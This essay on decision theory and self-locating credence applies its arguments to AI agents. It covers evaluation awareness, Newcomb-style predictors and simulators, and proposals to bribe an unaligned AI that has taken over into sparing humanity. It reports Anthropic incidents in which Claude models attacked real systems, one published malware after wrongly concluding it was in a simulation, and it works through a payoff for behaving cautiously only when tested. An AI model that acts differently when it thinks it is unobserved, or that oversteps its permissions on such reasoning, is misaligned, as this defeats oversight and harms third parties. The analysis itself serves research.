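AI developers also need to know whether their models can distinguish a trial from deployment. Papers and *system cards* (developers' published reports on their models) from 2025 and 2026 call this ability *evaluation awareness*. To measure it, some researchers ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test or real use and check its answers. Others count how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity to make it treat a situation as more or less like a test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

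The trading agent gives an idea of why these measurements matter. Suppose each run receives a hint about whether it is the trial or deployment, and the hint is correct 80 per cent of the time. The best policy is to be cautious when the hint says "trial" and bold when it says "deployment". The agent then passes the trial with probability 0.8 and is bold in deployment with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is

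0.8 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.72.

This is about twice the 1.33 it could get without a hint. A developer who wants the trial to predict behaviour in deployment therefore has reason to worry even if the model recognises tests only most of the time.

Measuring how well a model recognises tests may show something about its credence that it is being tested, or about the information its policy can use, but it does not measure how the model decides. To learn which decision theory the model follows, researchers would also have to vary the payoffs and the number of copies while keeping the evidence the same.

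Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides some evidence about models that misjudged their surroundings. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into other machines on a network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the real internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations, and each organisation's case involved a different model.

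In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted parts of the test.

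The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also began by treating real machines as part of the exercise. After breaking into one company's application, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the differences between the models, because these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The incidents also differ from the trading agent's problem, because the trading agent's observations are identical in both runs, whereas these models found evidence that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 misread this evidence. Opus 4.7 read it correctly but carried on.

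On the surface, Mythos 5 reasoned like an agent that first decides where it is and then acts on the likelier answer. As with the copied prisoner, that would be a poor way to decide even if Mythos 5's confidence had been justified, because it ignores the stakes. A small chance of serious harm to real systems can outweigh success in a simulated exercise. Anthropic likewise says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment.

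The incidents do not show that the model was following a credence-based theory, though. A model with the policy "publish only in simulations" would also have to judge whether it was in one, and could make the same mistake. Given the same information and values, CDT, EDT and UDT would have led to the same choices in these runs.

An experiment based on the trading agent could rule out some combinations. With enough runs, researchers could distinguish a model that is cautious 53 per cent of the time from one that is cautious 67 per cent of the time, if they knew it cared only about the stated payoffs. But a model that chose the optimum could be using UDT, CDT with SIA, or EDT with SSA. The payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 would be more informative if the model was always bold, because, of the three, only CDT with SIA permits that policy. If the model was always cautious, all three would remain possible.

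## Newcomb's predictor as a simulator of the agent

The trading agent's policy affected its payoff only through two runs of the same program. In other problems, the policy affects the payoff through something that need not be a copy of the agent, such as a forecast of what the agent will do. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

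Nozick saw two arguments, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen this, so the agent gets only $1,000. The second is that the contents of the opaque box are already settled, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. EDT follows the first argument and one-boxes, while CDT follows the second and two-boxes. Like EDT, UDT one-boxes, because with a perfect predictor the policy of one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

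A CDT agent might still one-box if it is unsure whether it is the original agent or the predictor's simulation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). You could base your choice on anything, including whether the name of a forgotten childhood friend has an even number of letters, so Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you. As you deliberate, you may be that copy, and then your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

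This idea suits an AI system better than a person, because anyone who has the AI's program can run it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also argues for one-boxing when the prediction comes from a simulation of the participant's thoughts, but warns that the right choice for an AI may be wrong for a human. A perfect simulation of a person may be impossible if the outside world can influence the room where the person deliberates.

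Cooper and colleagues show how little uncertainty the argument needs. If the agent is in the simulation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing, and if it is the real agent, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. With a credence of 1/2 in each, CDT favours one-boxing by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any credence above 1/1,001 in being simulated would be enough. But the argument assumes that the simulated instance cares about money that only the real one will receive.

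### A predictor that is right three times in four

If the predictor is only 75 per cent accurate, one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as flipping a fair coin. When the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability one half. When it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes.

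The agent now faces the Sleeping Beauty problem, since it makes one choice after heads and two after tails. The simulated instance corresponds to one of Beauty's two wakings after tails, so the agent's credence that it is simulated is 1/4 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

| Credence rule | Credence in being simulated | CDT's margin in favour of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/4 | ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250 |
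| SIA | 1/3 | ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667 |

Both agents one-box, but only SIA gives the two effects the right relative weight. A policy of one-boxing gains the million half the time and gives up $1,000 every time, for an average advantage of $499,000. SIA's margin is this figure divided by 1.5, the expected number of instances. SSA gives the simulated instance too little weight, which changes its choice when the transparent box contains enough money. If that box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be worth $750,000 on average, and two-boxing $650,000. An SIA follower would still favour one-boxing, by about $66,667, but an SSA follower would favour two-boxing by $50,000 and earn $100,000 less on average.

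### A twin who chooses twice

A coin and a simulation can imitate this predictor because the chance of finding the million rises linearly with the agent's probability of one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues also consider a case where the relationship is more complicated. The police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must either cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first choice, and she counts as defecting if she defects either time.

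The twins reason alike, so Dorothea takes her own policy as evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This formula describes a noisy majority vote. Suppose that on each of two occasions Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Multiplying out the probabilities of the possible votes gives F(p) exactly. Including the real Dorothea, there are seven instances, so she should assign credence 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of Theodora's simulations. SSA and SIA agree here because the number of instances is always the same.

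If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two votes are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her vote then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, in which case Dorothea gains 3. CDT's margin in favour of cooperating is therefore

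6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

The margin is zero at p ≈ 0.88, the ex ante optimal policy, and at p ≈ 0.36, the worst policy. These are worth about 2.19 and 1.68 respectively, compared with 2.08 for always cooperating or always defecting. CDT permits both zero-margin policies, as it permitted the worst policy for one version of the trading agent. It also permits always defecting, because the other two simulations would then both defect and Dorothea's vote could never change the outcome.

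### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce a dependence exactly only if it is a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's actions. In their second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She assigns that same probability to Theodora cooperating on both occasions. Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is then √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial.

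*Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT) handles such cases without any simulations. "Thirding" refers to the answer that SIA gives for Sleeping Beauty. GGT starts from a description of the possible situations, the payoffs, and a *dependence function* F for each person or thing whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. For a policy π, F(π) is how that person or thing, the *dependant*, behaves if the agent follows π. GGT then looks at what happens when the agent shifts its policy a small fraction ε of the way towards always taking action a. It describes the dependant's response with a weight ρ and a behaviour τ(a), chosen so that

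F(π + ε(a − π)) = F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)],

apart from terms that shrink faster than ε. The agent's action pulls the dependant towards τ(a), and ρ measures how fast the dependant moves in that direction compared with the agent. The credence in being in a situation s is then proportional to

ρ × (the expected number of times s occurs),

where ρ belongs to whoever acts in s. If the agent is in a dependant's place, it treats its choice of a as producing the behaviour τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ(a) can be a itself, which gives the same credences as SIA. Someone who takes no notice of the agent's policy can have a weight of zero.

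In the second twin story, Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea and 2 for Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, so her weight counts twice, and Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both of Theodora's choices are cooperative by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. CDT therefore favours cooperating by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. This agrees with the best policy before the story begins, which is always to cooperate and is worth 2.9.

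The general theorem requires every dependence function to be differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere. A policy is then compatible with CDT and GGT exactly when the slope of the ex ante expected utility is zero or negative in the direction of every action. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, as in Taylor's theorem about exact copies. But some bad policies also meet it, including the two that CDT permitted in the first twin story.

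No such method can work if the dependence has a sudden jump. Cooper and colleagues give a counterexample in which the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and leaving the bottle alone 0. The best policy is never to drink. But suppose an agent with this policy reconsiders. If it is in the predictor's place, poisoning the wine does no harm, because nobody will drink it. If it is the real agent, the wine is good and drinking it gains 1. Under CDT, the agent should therefore drink if it gives any credence to being the real agent.

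The agent could avoid this conclusion by giving some credence to facing a poisoned bottle, but its policy guarantees that no such bottle exists. Cooper and colleagues rule out such credences, along with those that give no weight to an exact copy that does exist. UDT recommends never drinking, because that policy has a value of 0, while drinking with probability p has a value of −100p.

The instances must also randomise independently, as the trading agent's runs had to. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not take. With independent coin tosses, choosing a box at random gains $0.50 on average. If the simulation and the agent share a toss, the agent always picks the empty box and should refuse to play. Under CDT, the real agent still takes a box, whatever it believes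 about the simulation, because it always expects one of the boxes to be worth more than $1.

### Are these credences beliefs?

Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies. If the predictor runs a simulation after tails, a credence of 1/3 in being simulated can be an ordinary belief, because the agent could be that simulation. The corresponding credence is harder to interpret when nobody runs a simulation. They suggest that the agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, on the grounds that only functional properties matter. But Theodora makes her own choices and does not always act as Dorothea does.

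A second difficulty is that GGT does not determine the credences. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that every problem allows infinitely many choices of ρ. For the 75 per cent predictor, the dependence function is F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of one-boxing. If the agent always one-boxes, ρ can be any number 2/3 or greater. The table compares three choices of ρ with the coin-and-simulation model.

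| Model | Credence in being the prediction | How much one-boxing there raises the chance of the million | CDT's margin in favour of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and simulation, with SIA | 1/3 | 1 | $332,667 |
| GGT with ρ = 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.75 | $299,400 |
| GGT with ρ = 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | $249,500 |
| GGT with ρ = 2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | $166,333 |

In every row, the odds of being the prediction multiplied by the effect of one-boxing there equal 1/2, the slope of F. Only this product affects the decision. An agent can double the odds and halve the effect without acting differently, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer a credence of 2/5 to one of 2/3, and these numbers seem to be accounting conventions rather than beliefs.

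The dependence function also assumes much of what a defender of CDT would dispute. Suppose the predictor studied the agent's genes at birth. Cooper and colleagues note that a CDT agent would then see no benefit in committing to one-boxing at any time after birth, because the commitment could not change the prediction. The policy they call ex ante optimal is the one EDT would choose in advance. If the genetic test is 75 per cent accurate, F is the same as before, and under GGT the agent can be 1/2 confident that it is the test. Someone who accepted CDT because correlation is not influence would have no reason to believe that the agent might be the test.

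Judging credences by their consequences is controversial. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with SIA or a version of SSA, although critics regard the resulting double counting and guaranteed losses as decisive objections.

A complexity prior is at least not chosen to produce a particular decision, but it gives the right credence here only by coincidence. Take the 75 per cent predictor with its coin, and assume that the worlds with heads and tails have equally long descriptions. If the pointer to the simulated instance is d bits longer than the pointer to the real one, then

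credence in being simulated = 1/(1 + 2^(d + 1)).

With d = 0, this credence is 1/3, as under SIA. If each instance after tails needs one more bit than the lone instance after heads, the credence is 1/4, as under SSA. With d = 9, the credence falls to 1/1,025, and CDT prefers two-boxing by about $23. The agent loses $499,000 on average, although the predictor is as accurate as before. The code needed to decode a simulation could easily add nine bits.

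The prior gives heads and tails the right probabilities, but the pointers introduce an error because the length of an address has nothing to do with how strongly the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy. The genetic test involves no simulated instance to point to, so UDASSA gives no credence to being one and CDT takes both boxes. UDT can use the same prior over worlds and one-box in both versions, as long as its model of the world includes the correlation between the prediction and its policy.

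### Agents that watch their own simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies AI agents that, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, see what their simulations did. For example, two agents play one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the twins' payoffs. Before they choose, a device runs their programs against each other and shows them the result.

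One simulation is not enough to make the agents cooperate. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, any agent that watches a simulation knows that it is itself real. Its choice can no longer influence its opponent, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

The remedy is to give the simulated agents the same device, so that the agents at each level watch a simulation before they choose. To stop this from going on forever, each request to the device fails with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. The pair at the deepest level has no simulation to watch and chooses first. The pair above sees the result and chooses, and so on up to the real pair, whose choices alone determine the payoffs.

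For the agents, this is like playing a repeated game in which they see a record of earlier rounds and choose without knowing whether another round will follow. If q is the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked, the real choice comes in round k with probability q^(k − 1)(1 − q). This is also the weight of round k in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts for q times as much as the one before. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, as Kovarik and colleagues prove.

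Cooperation can now be stable. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent that has seen only cooperation is 1 per cent confident that it is real. Defecting yields 5 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect too, for a payoff of 2. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. This reasoning works for a CDT agent because its opponent in a later round sees what it did.

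The 1 per cent credence also avoids most of the dispute between SIA and SSA. Within one run of the game, no two pairs have watched the same number of simulations, so if an agent knows this number, no other instance of it has exactly the same observations. SIA then gives the same credence as the version of SSA that counts only instances with the same observations, but not the same as the version that gave Beauty a credence of 2/3 in heads after she learned it was Monday.

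A complexity prior can break this agreement. If each level of simulation adds one bit to the pointer, the credence in being real rises from 1 per cent to 50.5 per cent. Defecting then looks worth about 3.5, and cooperation breaks down, even though the device and the payoffs are the same.

Because of this equivalence, the device also has the drawbacks of repeated games. Always defecting remains stable, and so do unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it has watched is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only if they all stand to gain, because each must first choose to delegate to a program that the device can simulate. A known limit on the number of simulations also undermines cooperation. If the device never runs more than 100, a pair that has watched 100 knows it is real and defects.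 A pair that has watched 99 then has nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller number.

All of this requires that agents cannot tell simulation from reality. One objection is that a conscious being could always tell, because a simulated mind would not be conscious. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true of humans, but they doubt that it applies to AI agents. An AI agent receives its observations as a stream of bits, and a simulation can in principle supply the same stream. Even if some advanced AI could recognise its own consciousness, simpler programs already go through tests that they cannot distinguish from deployment, and a programmer could make such a program reason explicitly about whether it is in a simulation.

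They also argue that an AI agent's uncertainty can be purely about its location, whereas a human who discovered that our world was simulated would have to revise most of what they believed about reality. This seems right, and it removes one reason to dismiss self-locating credence as a philosopher's invention. The argument does not apply to Dorothea's credence that she is Theodora, because Dorothea knows that nobody is simulating her.

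Whether anyone can build a convincing simulation depends on the task. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each also submits a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a number. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its output will move real money. If the programs instead had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build an indistinguishable copy of the banks' systems to simulate this convincingly.

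## An AI that is offered rewards by possible simulators

Cecile's simulation only has to fool two programs that each output a number, but David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) imagines simulators with the resources of many galaxies, who want to influence an AI that has just taken over its world. In his scenario, humanity or a similar civilisation builds a superintelligent AI that is *aligned*, meaning that it shares its makers' goals. The civilisation spreads through space and spends a small part of its wealth on simulating societies about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. If it spares its makers, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the base environment. If it harms its makers, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

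An unaligned AI that has really taken over a planet may be unable to rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares its makers, it gives up about one planet and can still take the rest of the universe. Matolcsi argues that most such AIs would find sparing them worthwhile. He traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on the SL4 message board in 2007, and notes that it appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

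The AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, then rewrite its own code so that it will leave people free on their planet for at least a billion years. It must do both before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated, and trying to find out early counts as a failure. The simulators therefore need to fool only a young AI. A real AI will become more confident that it is real as it colonises more space than anyone would bother to simulate, but by then it can no longer go back on its promise.

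Leaving people alive may lose the AI more than one planet, because it could delay the AI's expansion while distant galaxies move out of reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, and thinks enough people would be willing to give up ten times that.

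### Which AIs to count

In the comments on his post, Matolcsi gives a toy estimate of how likely such an AI is to be simulated. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. Suppose that life succeeds in aligning its AI in half of the branches, and that each successful civilisation runs two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. If a young AI knows these figures and that it comes from a civilisation on a single planet, Matolcsi thinks its credence in being simulated should clearly be 2/3.

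To check this, take one successful branch and one failed branch of equal weight. The successful branch contains one real aligned AI and two simulated unaligned AIs. The failed branch contains one real unaligned AI. An AI that knows it is unaligned must be one of three instances, two of them simulated, so its credence that it is simulated should be 2/3. But the aligned AI was also once a young AI on a single planet. If it had the same evidence then, there are four instances to count and the credence is 1/2. So 2/3 is correct only for an AI that already knows its goals differ from those of its makers.

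SSA's figures also depend on whether both branches exist. They are lower if there is only one world and chance decided its outcome, even when SSA counts only instances with the same evidence.

| Instances with the agent's evidence | Both branches exist | One world, SIA | One world, SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AIs only | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Unaligned and aligned AIs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Running more simulations can make up for a low chance of success. If life succeeds only one time in a thousand, each successful civilisation must run 1,998 simulations to bring an unaligned AI's credence that it is in a simulation back to 2/3.

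A real AI would know much more than the one in the toy estimate. For example, it would know the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it. Matolcsi argues that these details should not change its credence. Some of them may be very unlikely in the base environment, but an AI that cannot distinguish the two cases has no reason to think they are more likely in a simulation.

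### Extra bits for simulated locations

One commenter objected that an agent using Solomonoff's universal prior would not reason this way. A program that outputs the AI's observations has to compute the branching universe and pick a branch. If the AI is simulated, the program must also find the simulation within that branch, which takes extra bits. There may be many simulations, but they run later, when the universe has split into many more branches, few of which contain a civilisation that simulates this particular AI.

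Matolcsi replied that a real AI needs a pointer too. To find a real AI, the program must specify the branch, the Earth, and the AI's place and time on it. To find a simulated AI, it must specify the branch, the planet with the computer, and a place and time on the simulated Earth. The two descriptions seem equally long. If decoding the computer adds bits to the second, the simulators could instead let life evolve on a real planet and watch from space.

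Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had argued in an earlier post that decision theory would not save us from an unaligned AI, accepted this reply for simulators with only one possible simulation to run. But simulators can choose from a vast number of plausible histories, and the program must also specify which one they chose. Specifying one of 2^k equally likely histories takes k bits. Ten extra bits reduce the credence in the toy estimate from 2/3 to 2/(2 + 1,024), or about 0.2 per cent.

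Soares compared the simulators' task to guessing the positions of gas particles in a chamber, where the gas started out compressed in one corner and spread out long ago. Someone could easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost none of these arrangements would lead back to the corner if time were reversed. Similarly, simulators can invent plausible unaligned AIs, but hardly any will be AIs that the laws of physics produce from the Big Bang.

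Matolcsi answered that the AI, like the simulators, cannot calculate which histories follow from the Big Bang, so it cannot tell whether its own is one of them. This seems right for a young AI. The extra bits count against being simulated only if the AI can recognise that physics favours its history and that simulators would probably not have chosen it.

The two men agreed to bet $100 and let judges decide, but Soares conceded the point while they were still drafting the terms. He accepted that a simulation takes place in a probable branch of the universe, however many alternatives the simulators had. Simulators could also avoid guessing by finding a real alien civilisation that is about to launch an unaligned AI and seeing what it does. The commenter who had raised the Solomonoff argument was not convinced, because an ideal reasoner could still notice that no simulator had produced its exact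 environment. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice, which is a good reason for the rule that the AI must make its promise while it is young.

If the N simulations share an address as short as the real AI's, as the 1,024 simulations in one building do, the AI's credence that it is simulated is 1/2 for any N.

### How much the simulators must pay

Whether the AI should spare its makers is a separate question from how likely it is to be simulated. Suppose success and failure are equally likely. Sparing its makers costs a real AI c planets. A successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays r planets in total, so each simulated AI that spares its makers gets r/N. The calculation also needs some assumptions:

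- All the unaligned AIs have the same observations and follow the same policy.
- They value every real planet equally, whichever instance gets it.
- Planets inside a simulation are worth nothing to them.

Under UDT, the policy of sparing is worth ½r − ½c, so the AI spares its makers if r is greater than c. The number of simulations does not appear in the formula.

A CDT agent that counts instances, as SIA does, has a credence of N/(N + 1) in being simulated. For this agent, sparing is worth

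N/(N + 1) × r/N − 1/(N + 1) × c = (r − c)/(N + 1).

This is positive under the same condition, as expected from Taylor's theorem. More simulations make the agent more confident that it is simulated, but they also divide the payment into smaller parts, and the two effects cancel.

A CDT agent that splits its credence evenly between being real and being simulated values sparing its makers at ½ × r/N − ½ × c. It spares them only if each separate reward, r/N, exceeds the cost, c. The table shows the value of sparing, in planets, when r is 10 and c is 1.

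| Number of simulations | UDT | CDT, counting instances | CDT, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.09 | −0.45 |

The agent with the even split turns down a good offer when the simulators divide it among 100 simulations. An EDT agent with SIA can make the opposite mistake and accept a bad offer. If only one of the two outcomes is real, it counts the simulations twice, as it did Beauty's wakings, and spares its makers whenever N times r exceeds c. With 1,000 simulations, simulators could trick this agent into giving up a planet for a total payment of 0.1 planets.

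Soares argued in the comments that running more simulations doesn't make the survivors' offer worth more to the AI. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there, so that the AI seems a thousand times likelier to be simulated than real. If the survivors want the AI to give up its whole universe, it should still refuse, because everything they own is worth only a billionth as much to it as that universe. This point still holds, although Soares first used it to object to the whole proposal and withdrew that objection when another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet.

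Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that follows UDT and maximises expected utility, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be like that. He would rather give 10 planets in each of a million simulations than 10 million planets in one, because some AIs may respond to a high chance of being simulated. Spreading the reward this way would work on an AI that acts on whatever is most likely, but it could backfire with the evenly split agent. If sparing people means losing 100 planets because of the delay, a UDT agent accepts both offers, while the evenly split agent accepts only the 10 million planets in one simulation.

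The calculation also applies to a commenter's suggestion that the AI could defend itself with simulations of its own. After winning, it could use a small share of its resources to simulate its younger self many times, so that the younger self would be confident it could ignore humanity's offer. These simulations would lower the AI's credence that humans are simulating it, but they would not reduce the total reward that humans give. To change the decision under UDT, the later AI would have to reward its younger self for refusing. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to outbid people who would give many planets to save one. Simulators from other universes could complicate the bidding further.

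The unaligned AIs may want different things. Soares worried that survivors would not know whether to offer paperclips, staples or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the survivors could use a quantum random process to choose which AI to simulate, giving each AI the same probability it had of arising in the base environment. An AI with a rare goal would then seldom receive an offer, but it would also seldom be in a position to spare a planet, so the ratio of expected gain to expected loss would be the same for every goal. This works if the survivors' probabilities are accurate, or if the AI cannot tell where they are wrong.

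Soares also argued that an AI that cares about the experiences of its instances, rather than about the outside world, should treat the offer as a threat and ignore it. Such an AI might prefer that nobody simulated it, and the simulators would have no reason to simulate it if they expected it to refuse. Matolcsi tries to keep his offer from being a threat by ensuring that even an AI that refuses is glad to have existed. Whether he succeeds depends on the AI's values, but ten extra planets are clearly a benefit to an AI that wants paperclips.

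### How much the AI must leave out of account

So far, we have assumed that success and failure are equally likely. If life succeeds with probability q, an AI using UDT spares humanity when qr > (1 − q)c, where r is the payment and c is the cost. At q = 0.2, the payment must be more than four times the cost, so an offer of ten times the cost is enough.

Soares pointed out that a 20 per cent chance of success does not mean that humans succeed in 20 per cent of branches. We may be unsure whether alignment is easy enough for us, but if it is not, we may fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present. He calculated that if success required 75 fifty-fifty quantum events to go our way, the surviving humans could hardly buy a single star for those in the failed branches with everything they owned. The reward would have to be about 4 × 10^22 times what the AI gave up.

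An AI that has taken over may be able to work out how hard alignment was. Suppose it learns that humans had almost no chance of success, and it is offered ten times what it would give up by complying. If it updates on what it learned, it refuses. If it keeps using the 20 per cent chance of success that seemed reasonable before anyone knew, it accepts. Both AIs can ignore the question of which instance they are, so they differ only in whether they also ignore what they learned about alignment.

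Matolcsi doubted that the outcome could be settled so firmly only a few years in advance, because accidents, wars and illnesses change who works on the problem. He also argued that the relevant chance is that of survival by any civilisation similar enough to ours to make the same offer, including one that separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares agreed that survivors are much easier to find among civilisations that separated from ours 50 years ago, since different people would have been born. But he replied that those survivors would have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to favour ours.

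### Insurance before the outcome is known

A commenter proposed that civilisations share the burden of rewarding AIs that spare their makers. In one example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI, and the inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Before anyone knows the outcome, they would all like to agree that the planets that keep control will give resources to the AIs on the planets that lose it, in exchange for those AIs sparing their makers. Each planet's chance of destruction then falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because people die only if all three planets lose control. In return, each planet has a 3/8 chance of keeping control while at least one other loses it, in which case it must give up some of its resources.

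Soares objected that competent civilisations would learn that they are competent before signing. Nobody shares cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. The smoker might say that everyone would have joined before looking for tumours, but the others can answer that they do not smoke.

The commenter compared this with *counterfactual mugging*, a standard test case for UDT. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you much more, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. An agent using UDT pays, because paying was a good policy before the toss. The predictor could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. You could then work out the result by thinking, just as a civilisation might work out how competent it is. The commenter's answer to the smoker was that he could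 have joined at the age of ten.

Soares replied that there is no good general account of how to be updateless about facts you could work out by reasoning. In the example with pi, he suggested, the predictor is paying for a decision that does not depend on the digit. You should take the money if it is worth more than what you could gain by using the digit. This is harder when the fact is your own competence, because you use that competence to judge the offer. Soares compared the insurance to a contract that becomes void if you think about it too hard.

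Another commenter pointed out that the agreement would be carried out by the aligned AI we might build, not by us. That AI could reason well without using the fact that its makers were competent. It could take account of everything in their history except the general truths about alignment that determine whether such a history ends in success. This seems a good answer to the worry about competence, but it doesn't explain why the AI should disregard those truths and not others. If it reasoned from a prior from before the Big Bang, it might be committed to insuring every possible form of life.

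Alignment failures may also be correlated. If alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, the insurance pool will have many claimants and few contributors. The commenter who proposed the pool thought that, even then, more than one similar civilisation in a thousand would survive. By Matolcsi's estimate of the resources lost to a year's delay, one survivor could compensate 999 unaligned AIs with about a hundred-thousandth of its resources. If only one in a billion survived, compensating every unaligned AI at the same rate would take ten times each survivor's resources. The insurance therefore works only if enough civilisations survive, whichever decision theory is used.

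### A civilisation that already knows it won

Suppose a civilisation would give up V planets to save its own people, and that success and failure are equally likely. Before the outcome is known, a policy of paying r planets after success in exchange for rescue after failure is worth ½V − ½r to the civilisation. The AI needs more than c planets to agree, so both sides gain if r is between c and V. If c is one and V is a million, a wide range of payments would benefit both. Someone who thinks Earth is worth no more than any other planet has no reason to join, and Matolcsi accepts that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare.

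After success, the civilisation knows that its people are safe. If it updates on this and cares only about its own world, it loses r by giving the reward and gains nothing. A CDT agent would not give the reward even if it cared about people in other branches, because doing so does not cause an AI elsewhere to spare anyone. A UDT agent gives the reward because its policy also covers the case in which the civilisation lost.

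Simulations cannot solve this part of the problem, because the civilisation that won knows the outcome. The AI does not know it if it might be in a simulation, which gives even a CDT agent a reason to spare its makers. But if the AI expects the winners to stop caring about the bargain, it should expect no reward, however many simulations they might run.

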